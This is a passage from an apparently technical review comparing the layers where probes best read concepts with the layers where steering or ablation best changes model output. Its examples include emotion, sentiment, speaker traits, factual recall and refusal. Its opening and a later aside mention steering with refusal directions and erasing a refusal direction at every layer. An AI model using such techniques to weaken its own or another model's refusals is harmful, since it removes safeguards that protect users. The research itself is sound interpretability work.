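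Directions that separate kinds of refusal, or harmful prompts from harmless ones, may not control refusal as precisely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusals on safety grounds to refusals of requests too vague to answer. But steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing more of what the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a harm signal identified every harmful prompt without a false alarm, but steering with it did not increase refusal of harmful requests alone at any layer or strength.

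Labelling also can't explain every gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering, since Sadeghi and Becker found such a gap for truthfulness using the same labels for both. For refusal, one could test the labelling explanation by training separate probes for harm and refusal at every layer and both token positions, with enough requests where the two differ to tell them apart, and then steering with each direction at the same layers and positions. If labelling fully explains the gap, the refusal probe should be most accurate where steering changes refusals most, and the harmfulness probe where steering most changes the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm.

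## Emotion, topic and speech: where the peaks separate and where they coincide

Harm and refusal are easy to confuse, so a gap between the best layers for probing and steering refusal may come from the labels. Emotion largely avoids this problem, because researchers can build both the probe and the steering vector from the same joyful text, and anyone can check whether the steered model's answers sound joyful. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the two peaks coincide by measuring how well emotion could be read and steered at each layer of three models that accept text, audio and images.

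### Steering emotion at every layer

The data contain 25 examples for each combination of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) and three kinds of input. At each layer, Wang and colleagues computed the mean difference between examples of an emotion and neutral ones, then removed its components along the two main axes of variation in the data. They added the resulting direction, at up to 0.12 times the length of the activation, while the model answered neutral prompts. The steering effect is the average rise in the target emotion's probability, according to the classifier that scored the answers.

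The full sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni covered 28 layers, three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, for a total of 16,800 answers. Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. At the higher strength, joy peaked at layer 18 with a rise of 0.194, anger at layer 17 with 0.079 and sadness at layer 20 with 0.040. At the lower strength, sadness had a second peak at layer 5. For the three emotions combined, the peak was at layer 20 in the paper's main comparison and at layer 19 in a later analysis.

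The probes were most accurate at layer 27, the last in the model, where transfer accuracy was about 0.56 (chance is 0.20). Because the probes had to transfer from audio or images to text, this peak shows where the model represents emotion most similarly across these kinds of input.

In Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 32 layers, probing worked best at layer 25 and steering at layer 15. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, which has 36 layers, probing instead worked best at the earlier layer, 10, and steering at layer 19.

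### The 26-fold gap

Wang and colleagues report that steering joy in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni is about 26 times as effective as steering at the probe-best layer. The figure comes from a separate test with 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
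| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold gap (0.549 / 0.021) compares four steered layers with one. With one layer in each case, the ratio is 0.152 / 0.021, or about seven. Wang and colleagues conclude that the position of the layers matters more than their number, because going from one layer to four multiplies the effect by only 3.6. In absolute terms, however, the number of layers matters more. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the probability of joy, and steering three more layers adds another 0.40.

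Neither ratio is reliable, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero and dividing by it can give almost any number. A fairer test of position would steer four late layers, such as 24 to 27, at the same strength. The number of layers steered can matter a lot by itself, as it did in *Stories in Space*, where only steering over a range of layers affected the output. Wang and colleagues also steered 12 pairs of layers. For joy, steering both layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects in eight of the pairs. For sadness, half of the pairs did worse than the best single layer.

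The interval for layer 18 narrowly includes zero and overlaps with the one for layer 27. But the sweep, which used 100 answers per setting, also found a clear effect of joy at layer 18 and almost none at layer 27. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that joy is easier to steer at layer 18. The random directions show that general disturbance does not explain this. However, the direction used at layer 27 may still be poor. The paper's abstract says the random directions rule this out, but they don't test how good the mean difference is at each layer. Training a vector at layer 27 would test this better.

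The evidence for sadness and anger is much weaker. To check the classifier, Wang and colleagues steered all four layers and had GPT-5.5 score the answers to 150 prompts. The joy score rose by 0.246, but the sadness and anger scores rose by only 0.023 and 0.024. If steering four layers hardly makes the text sound angrier, the exact layer where anger peaks in the single-layer sweep means little.

### Is there a shared band for steering?

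The steering peaks lie 74, 48 and 54 per cent of the way through the three models, while the probe peaks lie at 100, 81 and 29 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the steering band an architectural invariant and recommend choosing layers from it. Three models are too few to show this, because layers picked at random, one from each model, would all fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. Sadeghi and Becker's best steering layers for LLaMA-3.1-8B also lie outside the band, about a third of the way through the model for truthfulness and about nine tenths for sentiment.

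MiniCPM is a doubtful case. Steering joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, whereas the equivalent intervention in Phi-4 raised it by 0.415. Two of the layers steered in MiniCPM, 18 and 22, are close to its supposed steering peak at layer 19. When the effect is this small, noise can easily determine where the curve peaks. MiniCPM is also the only one of the three models in which steering peaks after probing, and the one for which Wang and colleagues' formula for predicting the steering peak is off by nine layers.

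None of the three models met the correlation criterion, as their correlations were all positive, from 0.36 to 0.55. After Qwen2.5-Omni missed it, Wang and colleagues made the peak gap their main criterion for the other two models. Their plan allowed either criterion, but a gap of five layers is easy to reach when a curve is flat or noisy. Two layers picked at random from 28 are at least five apart 70 per cent of the time.

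Results from the three models contradict the strict assumption that the peaks coincide, most convincingly for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni. They are weaker evidence against the looser form of that assumption, because the probe in Qwen2.5-Omni was already close to its peak accuracy at layer 20, where steering worked best.

### Emotion in models that speak

The layer where a probe works best can also depend on which emotions it has to tell apart. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines a 32-layer speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Probes separated angry from happy speech best at layer 27 (accuracy 0.767), but angry from surprised speech best at layer 11 (0.925). A single best layer for "emotion" averages over differences like this, which may be one reason the probe peak varies so much between models. The study steered only at layers 0, 8 and 24, so it can't show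 whether the steering peak moves too.

In the text-to-speech model IndexTTS2, the peaks roughly coincide. *CoCoEmo* (2026) steered each layer and measured the probability that the resulting speech expressed the target emotion. Steering worked best at layers 6 and 8, where the activations for different emotions are also easy to separate. Steering was less effective in shallower layers, although emotions are easy to separate there too. The study attributes this to the emotional information IndexTTS2 also takes in from its input, which can override an early edit. At layer 0, steering made the speech much harder to understand.

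### Sentiment and topic in diffusion models

Most language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts from corrupted text, such as a row of masked tokens, and refines all positions in parallel over many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared probing with steering in four such models. Two of them, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer architecture and training text but different training losses, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of the loss.

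The sentiment probes read film reviews in which half of the tokens were masked. To steer, Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and shifted the features that differed most between positive and negative reviews. They changed three neighbouring layers at a time. The swing is the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest push in one direction and the strongest in the other. The results for MDLM were:

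| Layers steered | Probe accuracy at these layers | Swing in percentage points | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 | 51 |
| 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 | 49 |
| 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 | 46 |
| 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 | 43 |

Probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, while steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. Steering layers 7 to 9, the group centred on the best probe layer, would still produce 95 per cent of the best swing (70.3 against 74.2), so the practical loss is small, although Zhou and colleagues call the gap a stark dissociation. Steering the earlier layers also damaged the text slightly more, so a comparison at equal damage might narrow the difference. Layers 5 to 7 were the earliest group tested, so the true steering peak could lie before layer 5.

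In SEDD, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, and steering worked far better at layers 8 to 10 (a swing of 90.8 points) than at layers 5 to 7 (38.8 points), so the two peaks are close together near the end of the model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference from MDLM to the training loss. Probe accuracy at layers 5 to 7 also differs between the models. It is within 2 points of the best in MDLM, but up to 4.6 points below the best in SEDD. In both models, steering worked best at layers where the probe's accuracy for sentiment was close to its highest.

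The other two models complicate the explanation based on training loss. Dream, with 28 layers, was trained with the same kind of loss as MDLM but shows no gap. Its probes peaked at layer 17 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic (such as sport or business news), and steering worked best at the same two layers in the steering comparisons. LLaDA, with 32 layers, was also trained with this kind of loss. Its sentiment probe peaked at layer 23, and steering worked best at layer 26. Zhou and colleagues see a mild dissociation like MDLM's, but they compare layer 26 with layer 14, where individual features separated the classes most strongly. Measured from the probe peak, the gap is only three layers and runs in the opposite direction to MDLM's.

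These matches are also coarse. Zhou and colleagues trained autoencoders at only four layers of each of the two larger models. In LLaDA they used layers 8, 14, 20 and 26, so they could not steer at layer 23. Probe accuracy at layers 23 and 26 differed by just 0.1 percentage points.

Steering at a poorly chosen layer can still work if the strength is high enough. The comparison of layer groups used strengths between −3 and 3. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues still steered SEDD at layers 5 to 7, to keep it comparable with MDLM, but tried strengths up to 20. Averaged over sentiment, topic and style, a classifier's confidence that the text had the intended property rose from 33 to 98 per cent. The text also became much less natural, with perplexity rising from 48 to 84.

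### Speaker traits and transcription errors

Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* tests whether moving the activations for a higher-error group towards those for a lower-error group helps. It compares three 24-layer recognisers and measures the change in word error rate. This rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

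For speaker sex in Whisper, probing worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the two curves were uncorrelated. For age in HuBERT, probing peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the curves. On a second set of recordings, steering HuBERT with probe directions for age gave a correlation of 0.51. The small gap for HuBERT depends partly on the probe. The one that peaked at layer 13 separated teenagers from people in their forties, while a probe for five age groups peaked at layer 8.

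The steering peaks are less certain than the probe peaks because steering had so little effect. The study searched over many settings and then repeated 22 selected tests, in which the largest reduction in word error rate was below 0.7 percentage points. In one of the better results for HuBERT, the rate for teenagers fell from 27.6 to 27.2 per cent. The gains for speaker sex in Whisper were about 0.2 points. With effects this small, the peak at layer 23 could easily be due to chance.

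The speech experiments also judge an edit by the word error rate, not by the concept that the probe reads, which is the speaker's sex. In the emotion experiments, a successful edit makes the text more joyful. An edit to a speech model could completely change how it represents a speaker's sex without affecting the transcript, because sex may not be what causes the errors. One edit in Whisper raised the share of male speakers whom a probe at the next layer classified as female from 5.5 to 99.9 per cent, yet the word error rate fell by only 0.24 points. A similar edit in the third recogniser, Wav2Vec2, shifted the next layer's probe just as much, but the shift had almost vanished by the last layer, and the error rate rose slightly.

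The HuBERT results show that probe accuracy can sometimes narrow the search for a good layer. The Whisper results are weak evidence for the opposite, because little benefit was available at any layer.

### One causal layer under a perfect probe

The probe in Chameleon-7B, a model that reads and generates both text and images, scored 100 per cent at all 32 layers, but its task was easy. It had to distinguish prompts about following directions on a grid from prompts about true-or-false logic, and the two kinds use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "and" and "or" in the other.

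*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* also tests at which layers the model relies on a particular direction to solve these problems. The direction is the difference between the average embeddings of text and image tokens. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on the logic problems by 5.6 points. The drop was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, and no more than 6 points at each of layers 0 to 4. Removing the direction at layer 20 did not lower accuracy.

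A second probe used only each activation's position along this direction. It too had perfect accuracy at layer 5, and the study concludes that reading and causal effect coincide there. But this probe also averaged 98 per cent accuracy over layers 7 to 15, and probes restricted to random directions were almost as accurate. Its accuracy could therefore help rule out the late layers, where it averaged 68 per cent, but could not single out layer 5.

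Layer 5 is where removing the direction does the most damage, but adding more of the direction over layers 0 to 7 never improved navigation, so layer 5 is also not a steering peak in the usual sense. Qwen3-VL-8B likewise shows that removing a direction can have a large effect at a layer where strengthening it has almost none. Removing its version of the direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, while adding or amplifying the direction there changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The study suggests that the model already uses this information about as fully as it can.

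### The peaks side by side

The table gives the best layers for reading and changing each concept. "Changing" means steering for every model except Chameleon-7B, where it means ablation.

| Model (layers) | Concept | Best for reading | Best for changing | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | Emotion | 27 | 20 | Emotion of the written answer |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | Emotion | 25 | 15 | Emotion of the written answer |
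| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | Emotion | 10 | 19 | Emotion of the written answer |
| IndexTTS2 | Emotion | High at 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | Emotion of the speech |
| MDLM (12) | Sentiment | 8 | 5–7 | Share of positive texts |
| SEDD (12) | Sentiment | 11 | 8–10 | Share of positive texts |
| Dream (28) | Sentiment | 17 | 17 | Steering comparison, four candidate layers |
| Dream (28) | Topic | 23 | 23 | Steering comparison, four candidate layers |
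| LLaDA (32) | Sentiment | 23 | 26 | Steering comparison, four candidate layers |
| Whisper (24) | Speaker sex | 9 | 23 | Word error rate |
| HuBERT (24) | Speaker age | 13 | 12 | Word error rate |
| Chameleon-7B (32) | Navigation or logic | All 32 | 5 | Accuracy lost through ablation |

The distance between the peaks varies, and either can come first. Steering peaks much later than probing in MiniCPM and Whisper, but these two models also have the least convincing steering effects. In the other models that the studies steered, the best layers for steering are before the probe peak or within about three layers of it. The main exception is sentiment in two of Sadeghi and Becker's models, where steering peaked at least 10 layers after probing, though the unequal side-effect budgets may have contributed.

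The effect lost by intervening at the layer where the probe is most accurate varies much more than the distance between that layer and the best one for intervention. In MDLM, the layers around the probe peak recover 95 per cent of the available effect, while in Qwen2.5-Omni the probe's best layer recovers almost none of it. Probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni kept rising slowly up to the last layer, so choosing the highest score meant intervening where there were no later layers to process the change.

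## Why a concept stays readable after the model has used it

In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes read emotion best at the last layer, where steering does almost nothing. This may be because one component writes the concept into the residual stream, later components read it to compute the output, and nothing has to erase it afterwards. After the last component that reads the concept, a probe can still find it, but changing it no longer affects the output.

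Elhage and colleagues measure the connection between two layers by multiplying the matrix the earlier layer uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix the later layer uses to read from it. Similarly, a component with input matrix W reads a concept along the direction u only if Wu is not zero. A probe has its own weights, so it can respond to u even when Wu is zero for every later component.

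### A ten-layer example

Suppose a model with ten layers classifies statements as true or false. Layer 3 writes +1 along u for a true statement and −1 for a false one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Layer 6 reads the value along u and sets the answer to TRUE if it is positive and FALSE if it is negative. Layer 8 copies the concept from another token and adds it along u as +1 or −1, without noise. Nothing else reads or writes along u, including the output matrix. The probe's only input is the value along u.

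After layer 3, the probe classifies a true statement correctly unless the noise is below −1. Its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84 per cent, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. After layer 8, the two copies add up to +2 or −2 while the noise stays the same, so accuracy rises to Φ(2) = 98 per cent.

To steer, we add 2u while the model processes false statements. This moves the average value along u from −1 to +1, so the model labels 84 per cent of false statements true instead of 16 per cent, provided we add 2u before layer 6 reads the value. To ablate, we set the value along u to zero. If layer 6's output is then random, it is right half the time.

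| Probe or edit placed after layer | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 50% | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| False statements called true after steering | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Correct answers after ablation | 84% | 50% | 84% | 84% |

The probe is most accurate from layer 8 onwards, while steering works equally well at any layer up to layer 5. The best layers for probing and steering are therefore at least three layers apart, and steering at the probe's best layer recovers none of the effect. A better direction would not help, because u is already the direction that layer 6 reads.

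Without the second copy, accuracy would be 84 per cent at every layer from 3 to 10. Choosing the earliest of these tied layers would give layer 3, where steering works. With the copy, the same rule gives layer 8. This may be why the earliest layer with near-best AUROC was a good place to steer truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's models, whose reading curves are flat, and why the same rule can give a layer that is too late when the curve rises slowly, as it does for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni.

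Steering in the example stops working all at once because there is only one reader. A real model may have several. If their contributions simply add up, the effect of steering after layer ℓ is

E(ℓ) = sum of e(r) over all readers r deeper than ℓ

where e(r) is the contribution of reader r. Suppose layers 6, 7 and 9 contribute 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Steering then has its full effect up to layer 5, half of it after layer 6, a fifth after layers 7 and 8, and none from layer 9 onwards. A gradual decline is therefore just as compatible with the account as a sudden one.

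Two of the example's simplifications affect late layers. First, real layers rescale the stream before reading it, so a push along u slightly shrinks everything else. At the strength Wang and colleagues used, 0.12 times the length of the activation, the shrinkage is less than 1 per cent if u is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Second, the output matrix may read part of the concept directly, so late steering may keep some effect. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that, in Qwen2-Audio, emotion information that the final readout does not use had a small effect that peaked in the middle of the model, while information aligned with the readout became more influential towards the output.

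### Why adding and removing work at different layers

In the example, steering works from the start, but ablation works only between layers 3 and 6. A steering vector added after layer 1 stays in the residual stream until layer 6 reads it. Ablation after layer 1 removes nothing, because layer 3 has not yet written the concept. So a failed ablation at an early layer is not evidence that steering would fail there.

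Most steering curves would not show the early part of the steering window, because researchers usually compute a new direction at each layer. In the example, the mean difference at layers 0 to 2 would be pure noise. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by adding the layer 13 vector from Llama 2 7B Chat at other layers. They found that the steering effect dropped steeply around layer 17, as one would expect if the main components that read the concept were near that depth.

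Ablation can also fail because a later layer writes the concept again. If a component at layer 9 also read u, ablation after layer 4 would remove the concept from layer 6's input but not from layer 9's, because layer 8 adds its own copy. Erasing a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, avoids both problems.

Replacing the whole state at a token works over a third range of layers. It changes both the concept and the information from which later layers compute it, so it can work before layer 3 has written anything. The patches at the "Chicago" token worked this way.

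### When a fact leaves its token

The first detailed evidence on when models use stored information came from research on factual recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They tested the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

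The researchers wanted to find out which layers move information from the subject, "Beats Music", to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. They blocked the last token's attention to the subject, a method they call attention knockout. They did this in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, moved the window through the model, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words ("is owned by") at earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent.

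They also applied the logit lens to the last token of the subject and checked how many of its 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of related tokens kept rising through the layers to almost 50 per cent. The subject's token therefore kept gaining readable information in layers after the main transfer to the prompt's last token, much as accuracy in the example rises at layer 8.

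This evidence does not match the claim exactly, because the logit lens measured information about the subject in general. When attention extracted the correct answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's scores. Geva and colleagues also did not edit the subject's state at late layers. Their evidence shows when information leaves the subject, but not whether the particular fact stays readable there. Information can also reach the last token through other tokens or at layers before the blocked window.

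Their results suggest that the model uses only a few layers for the final reading of any one fact. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the correct answer was the top-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last token. On average, this happened at about two layers per prompt. Blocking attention to the subject lowered that share to 30 per cent.

Later studies found similar transfers in other models:

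- *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked the flow from the subject to the last token in two Mamba models, which use a different architecture from transformers. Blocking it in the late-intermediate layers again clearly lowered the probability of the correct token.
- *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that information about the subject and the relation reached the last token at layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts.
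- *All for One* (2025) studied mental arithmetic such as A + B + C in Llama-3-8B. Only layers 15 and 16 were critical for moving the numbers to the last token.

The components that write the fact vary more between models. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs contributed the most. In GPT-2, cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs removed about 88 per cent of the tokens related to the subject, while cancelling attention removed less than 30 per cent. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. A layer that suits one model family may therefore be wrong for another, even if both write a fact early and read it later.

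### Reading and editing the same token

To show that a concept outlasts its use, one has to read it and edit it at the same token and layer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, did this in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, with the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model needs to know the country but never writes it. Merin tested whether the country was readable at the city's last token, then replaced the whole state there with that of a city in another country:

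| After layer | 4 | 8–12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country read correctly | 54% | 94–96% | 94–96% | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Answer changed to the other capital | 82–84% | 82–84% | 72% | 58% | 0% |

The country is as readable after layer 24 as after layer 8, but replacing the state after layer 24 no longer changes any answer. Merin replaced the entire state, so a poorly chosen direction cannot explain the failure. The effect of the replacement declines gradually before layer 24, which suggests that several layers use the country or that different prompts rely on different layers.

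A narrower test showed that the country mattered, rather than some other property of the city. At layers 8, 12 and 16, Merin replaced only the part of the state that distinguishes the 25 countries. This changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of 1,038 pairs of cities, while replacing a random part of the same size changed none.

At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the state at that token changed at most 5 per cent of answers at any tested layer up to 20. By layer 24, replacing it changed every answer, presumably because the state now contained the capital. The last token therefore holds a readable copy of the country that the model doesn't seem to use at all. This differs from the account in which a concept stays readable after the model has used it.

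Merin located the end of the window more precisely in single-digit arithmetic. Replacing the state at the first digit's token after layer 21 gave the answer implied by the new digit in 78 per cent of pairs. The rate was 70 per cent after layer 22 and only 2 per cent after layer 23. Layer 23 must therefore be the last layer where reading that digit has a large effect on the answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same pattern in vision transformers that count objects in images. In middle layers, patching the tokens showing the objects changed the model's prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count well from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the prediction.

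### When the concept does not last

A model doesn't have to erase a concept after using it, but sometimes a later component does. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found components in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier components have written. If a component that uses the concept, or a later layer, removes it in this way, probe accuracy should fall after the model has used the concept. The layer where probe accuracy peaks would then be a better guide to where to steer.

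A concept can also become harder to read without any layer removing it. If later layers in the ten-layer example added unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2 along u, and layer 8 wrote no second copy, probe accuracy would fall from 84 to 67 per cent.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) report a concept that becomes nearly unreadable by the middle layers. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research, then used probes to read the other speaker's level of expertise. Accuracy peaked at 79 per cent at layer 8 of 80 and fell by layer 40 to near chance, which is 25 per cent for four levels. The speaker's own level, which the model's instructions describe, stayed readable with over 60 per cent accuracy at every layer. With only 56 examples for each probe, the researchers cannot tell whether the model deleted the other speaker's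 level or other information obscured it.

In the same study, edits worked at late layers instead of early ones. Adding the difference between two conversations with different levels of expertise had about 1 per cent of its full effect at layer 8 and over 90 per cent from layer 40. Part of this rise comes from how Okamoto and Sarti score an edit. They measure how far it shifts the output of a probe at the last layer, so the score necessarily approaches 1 as the edit gets closer to that layer. But late edits also replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while edits at layer 8 hardly changed them. A late edit can fail because the model has already used the concept, even if the concept is still readable, but this doesn't explain why an early edit would fail.

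### The order of events in Qwen2.5-Omni

Wang and colleagues explain their results for emotion in a similar way. They used the logit lens to find out when Qwen2.5-Omni starts to favour the word for an emotion. In 90 runs, 30 each for joy, anger and sadness, the word's median rank in the vocabulary was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Together with their other measurements, this gives the following order:

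| Event | Layer |
|---|---|
| Steering has its largest effect | 19 |
| Probe reaches 95 per cent of its peak accuracy | 20 |
| Emotion word enters the top 50 | 23 |
| Probe accuracy peaks | 27 |

On their interpretation, the emotion is already stable at layer 19, but the model has not yet used it to choose words. By layer 27 it has, so changing the emotion there comes too late to affect that choice. If so, the components that read the emotion and turn it into words would be at about layers 20 to 23, and the probe at layer 27 would be reading what remains afterward.

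The evidence for this order is weak. The measured steering peak ranges from layer 18 to layer 20, so steering may peak before the probe levels off or at the same layer. Wang and colleagues had predicted that the steering peak would be within four layers of the point where the word appears. It was exactly four layers away, but would have been five if they had used the peak at layer 18. Their other two predictions were that the probe would level off before the word appeared and that it would level off after, so one of them was almost certain to be right.

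The logit lens also cannot show which components read the emotion, only the layer at which the residual stream starts to favour the word. Although adding the emotion direction at layer 27 failed, adding a vector there that points directly towards the output weights for "joyful" should still make that word more likely.

Probe accuracy may also be high near the output because the probe detects the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on written reasoning in which Qwen3.5-4B names wrong candidates before it reaches the correct answer. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 97 per cent of the time, while one for the final answer was right only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance (19 per cent). The next name was unreadable at layer 16, but probes predicted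 it with 91 per cent accuracy at layer 20 and 97 per cent at layer 28.

This doesn't happen everywhere. In Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next name, though the task and the type of probe were also different. When a concept is easiest to read in a late layer, the probe may be detecting either a leftover copy of the concept or the next word. Replacing what the probe reads could distinguish the two, because this should change the next word if the probe detects that word and change nothing if it detects a leftover copy.

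### A formula for the steering peak

Wang and colleagues turned their explanation into a formula with two factors:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the last layer. The first factor is positive only if accuracy exceeds the threshold θ, and the second only if more than τ layers remain. Steering should therefore work best where the concept is already readable and the model has enough layers left to act on it.

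They searched for the best θ and τ separately for each model:

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The two close matches are weak support, because the search adjusted two parameters, θ and τ, to match a single number, the peak layer. On a rising probe curve, a higher θ moves the predicted peak later and a higher τ moves it earlier. The fitted values also differ too much between models to describe a general rule. In Phi-4, where τ = 14, the formula predicts no effect from layer 17 onwards, but in Qwen2.5-Omni it allows some effect up to the second-to-last layer. A real test would fix θ and τ on some models and predict the peak in others.

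The failure on MiniCPM is more informative, because no choice of θ and τ could have avoided it. After the probe's peak, neither factor can be larger than it was at the peak, so the formula cannot predict a best steering layer later than the best probing layer. In MiniCPM, the probe peaks at layer 10, so the prediction is at least nine layers too early. The steering effect in MiniCPM is doubtful, but the formula would also be at least 14 layers too early for sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where Sadeghi and Becker found that steering peaked 14 layers after probing.

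The formula's second factor counts the remaining layers, but in the ten-layer example the effect of steering depends on whether any of those layers reads the concept. With θ = 0.5 and τ = 0, the formula correctly picks layer 3. But it predicts that steering at layer 8 has 40 per cent of the effect it has at layer 3, when it actually has none. With θ = 0.9, the formula would pick layer 8.

### Finding the readers

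A direct test would find the components that read the concept and check whether steering stops working after the last of them. Path patching can find these components because it lets a change reach only chosen later components, whereas ordinary activation patching lets it reach everything that follows.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. The method first replaces a sending head's output with its output on another prompt, holds all other attention heads at their original values, and records what the receiving component would compute. It then runs the original prompt again with only the receiver set to that recorded value. Any change in the model's output must have come through the path from sender to receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes this into a way to state and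 test claims about which paths matter.

In the ten-layer example, only the path from layer 3 to layer 6 would change the answer, out of all the paths from layer 3. In a real model, one could measure each reader's contribution e(r) and use the sum E(ℓ) to predict the steering curve before measuring it. If steering failed at a layer that still had strong readers after it, the account would be wrong for that concept. Backup heads could complicate the comparison between the predicted and measured curves.

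Testing every path separately takes many runs. Edge attribution patching takes less compute because it uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this kind of estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced a refusal vector through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. About 8 to 11 per cent of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85 per cent of the vector's effect. The most important connections led to MLPs, the output matrix, and the part of attention that determines what information a head moves. Almost none led to the part that determines which tokens a head attends to. Steering lost only 9 per cent of its effect on average when the researchers kept every head attending to tokens as it did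 without steering, but 64 per cent when they instead held the information that the heads move at its unsteered value.

Which components read a steering vector seems to depend more on the layer than on the exact vector. Cheng and colleagues compared the mean-difference vector with two trained vectors in the two smaller models. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but the sets of connections they used overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. In Gemma, which they steered at layer 15, the important heads for one of the trained vectors included some in layers 15, 16, 17, 22 and 23. Because the heads are spread across these layers, steering refusal should lose its effect gradually over them. A little of the effect might remain even after the last head, since some connections lead straight to the output matrix.

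Cheng and colleagues did not test this prediction because they steered each model at only one layer, the best one for the mean difference. Repeating the analysis at several layers, with a probe at each, would show whether steering has less effect as fewer later components remain to use the concept, even while the probe can still read it.

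## Why a concept can be readable before steering works

Steering can also fail in layers long before the model uses the concept. In the speech model IndexTTS2, for example, emotions are easy to separate in shallow layers where steering has little effect. A leftover copy of the concept cannot explain this, because in the ten-layer example steering works from the first layer. Steering only requires the added direction to last until a later layer reads it. When early steering fails, later components may not read the direction, or later layers may cancel it. The probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept, in which case adding the probe's direction would not change the concept.

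### Whether a direction points at the answer

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa argues that steering works once the direction points towards the word the model should output. Billa tests this with the logit lens, used as a measure of accuracy at each layer:

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top-scoring token in W · LN(h(ℓ)) is the correct answer

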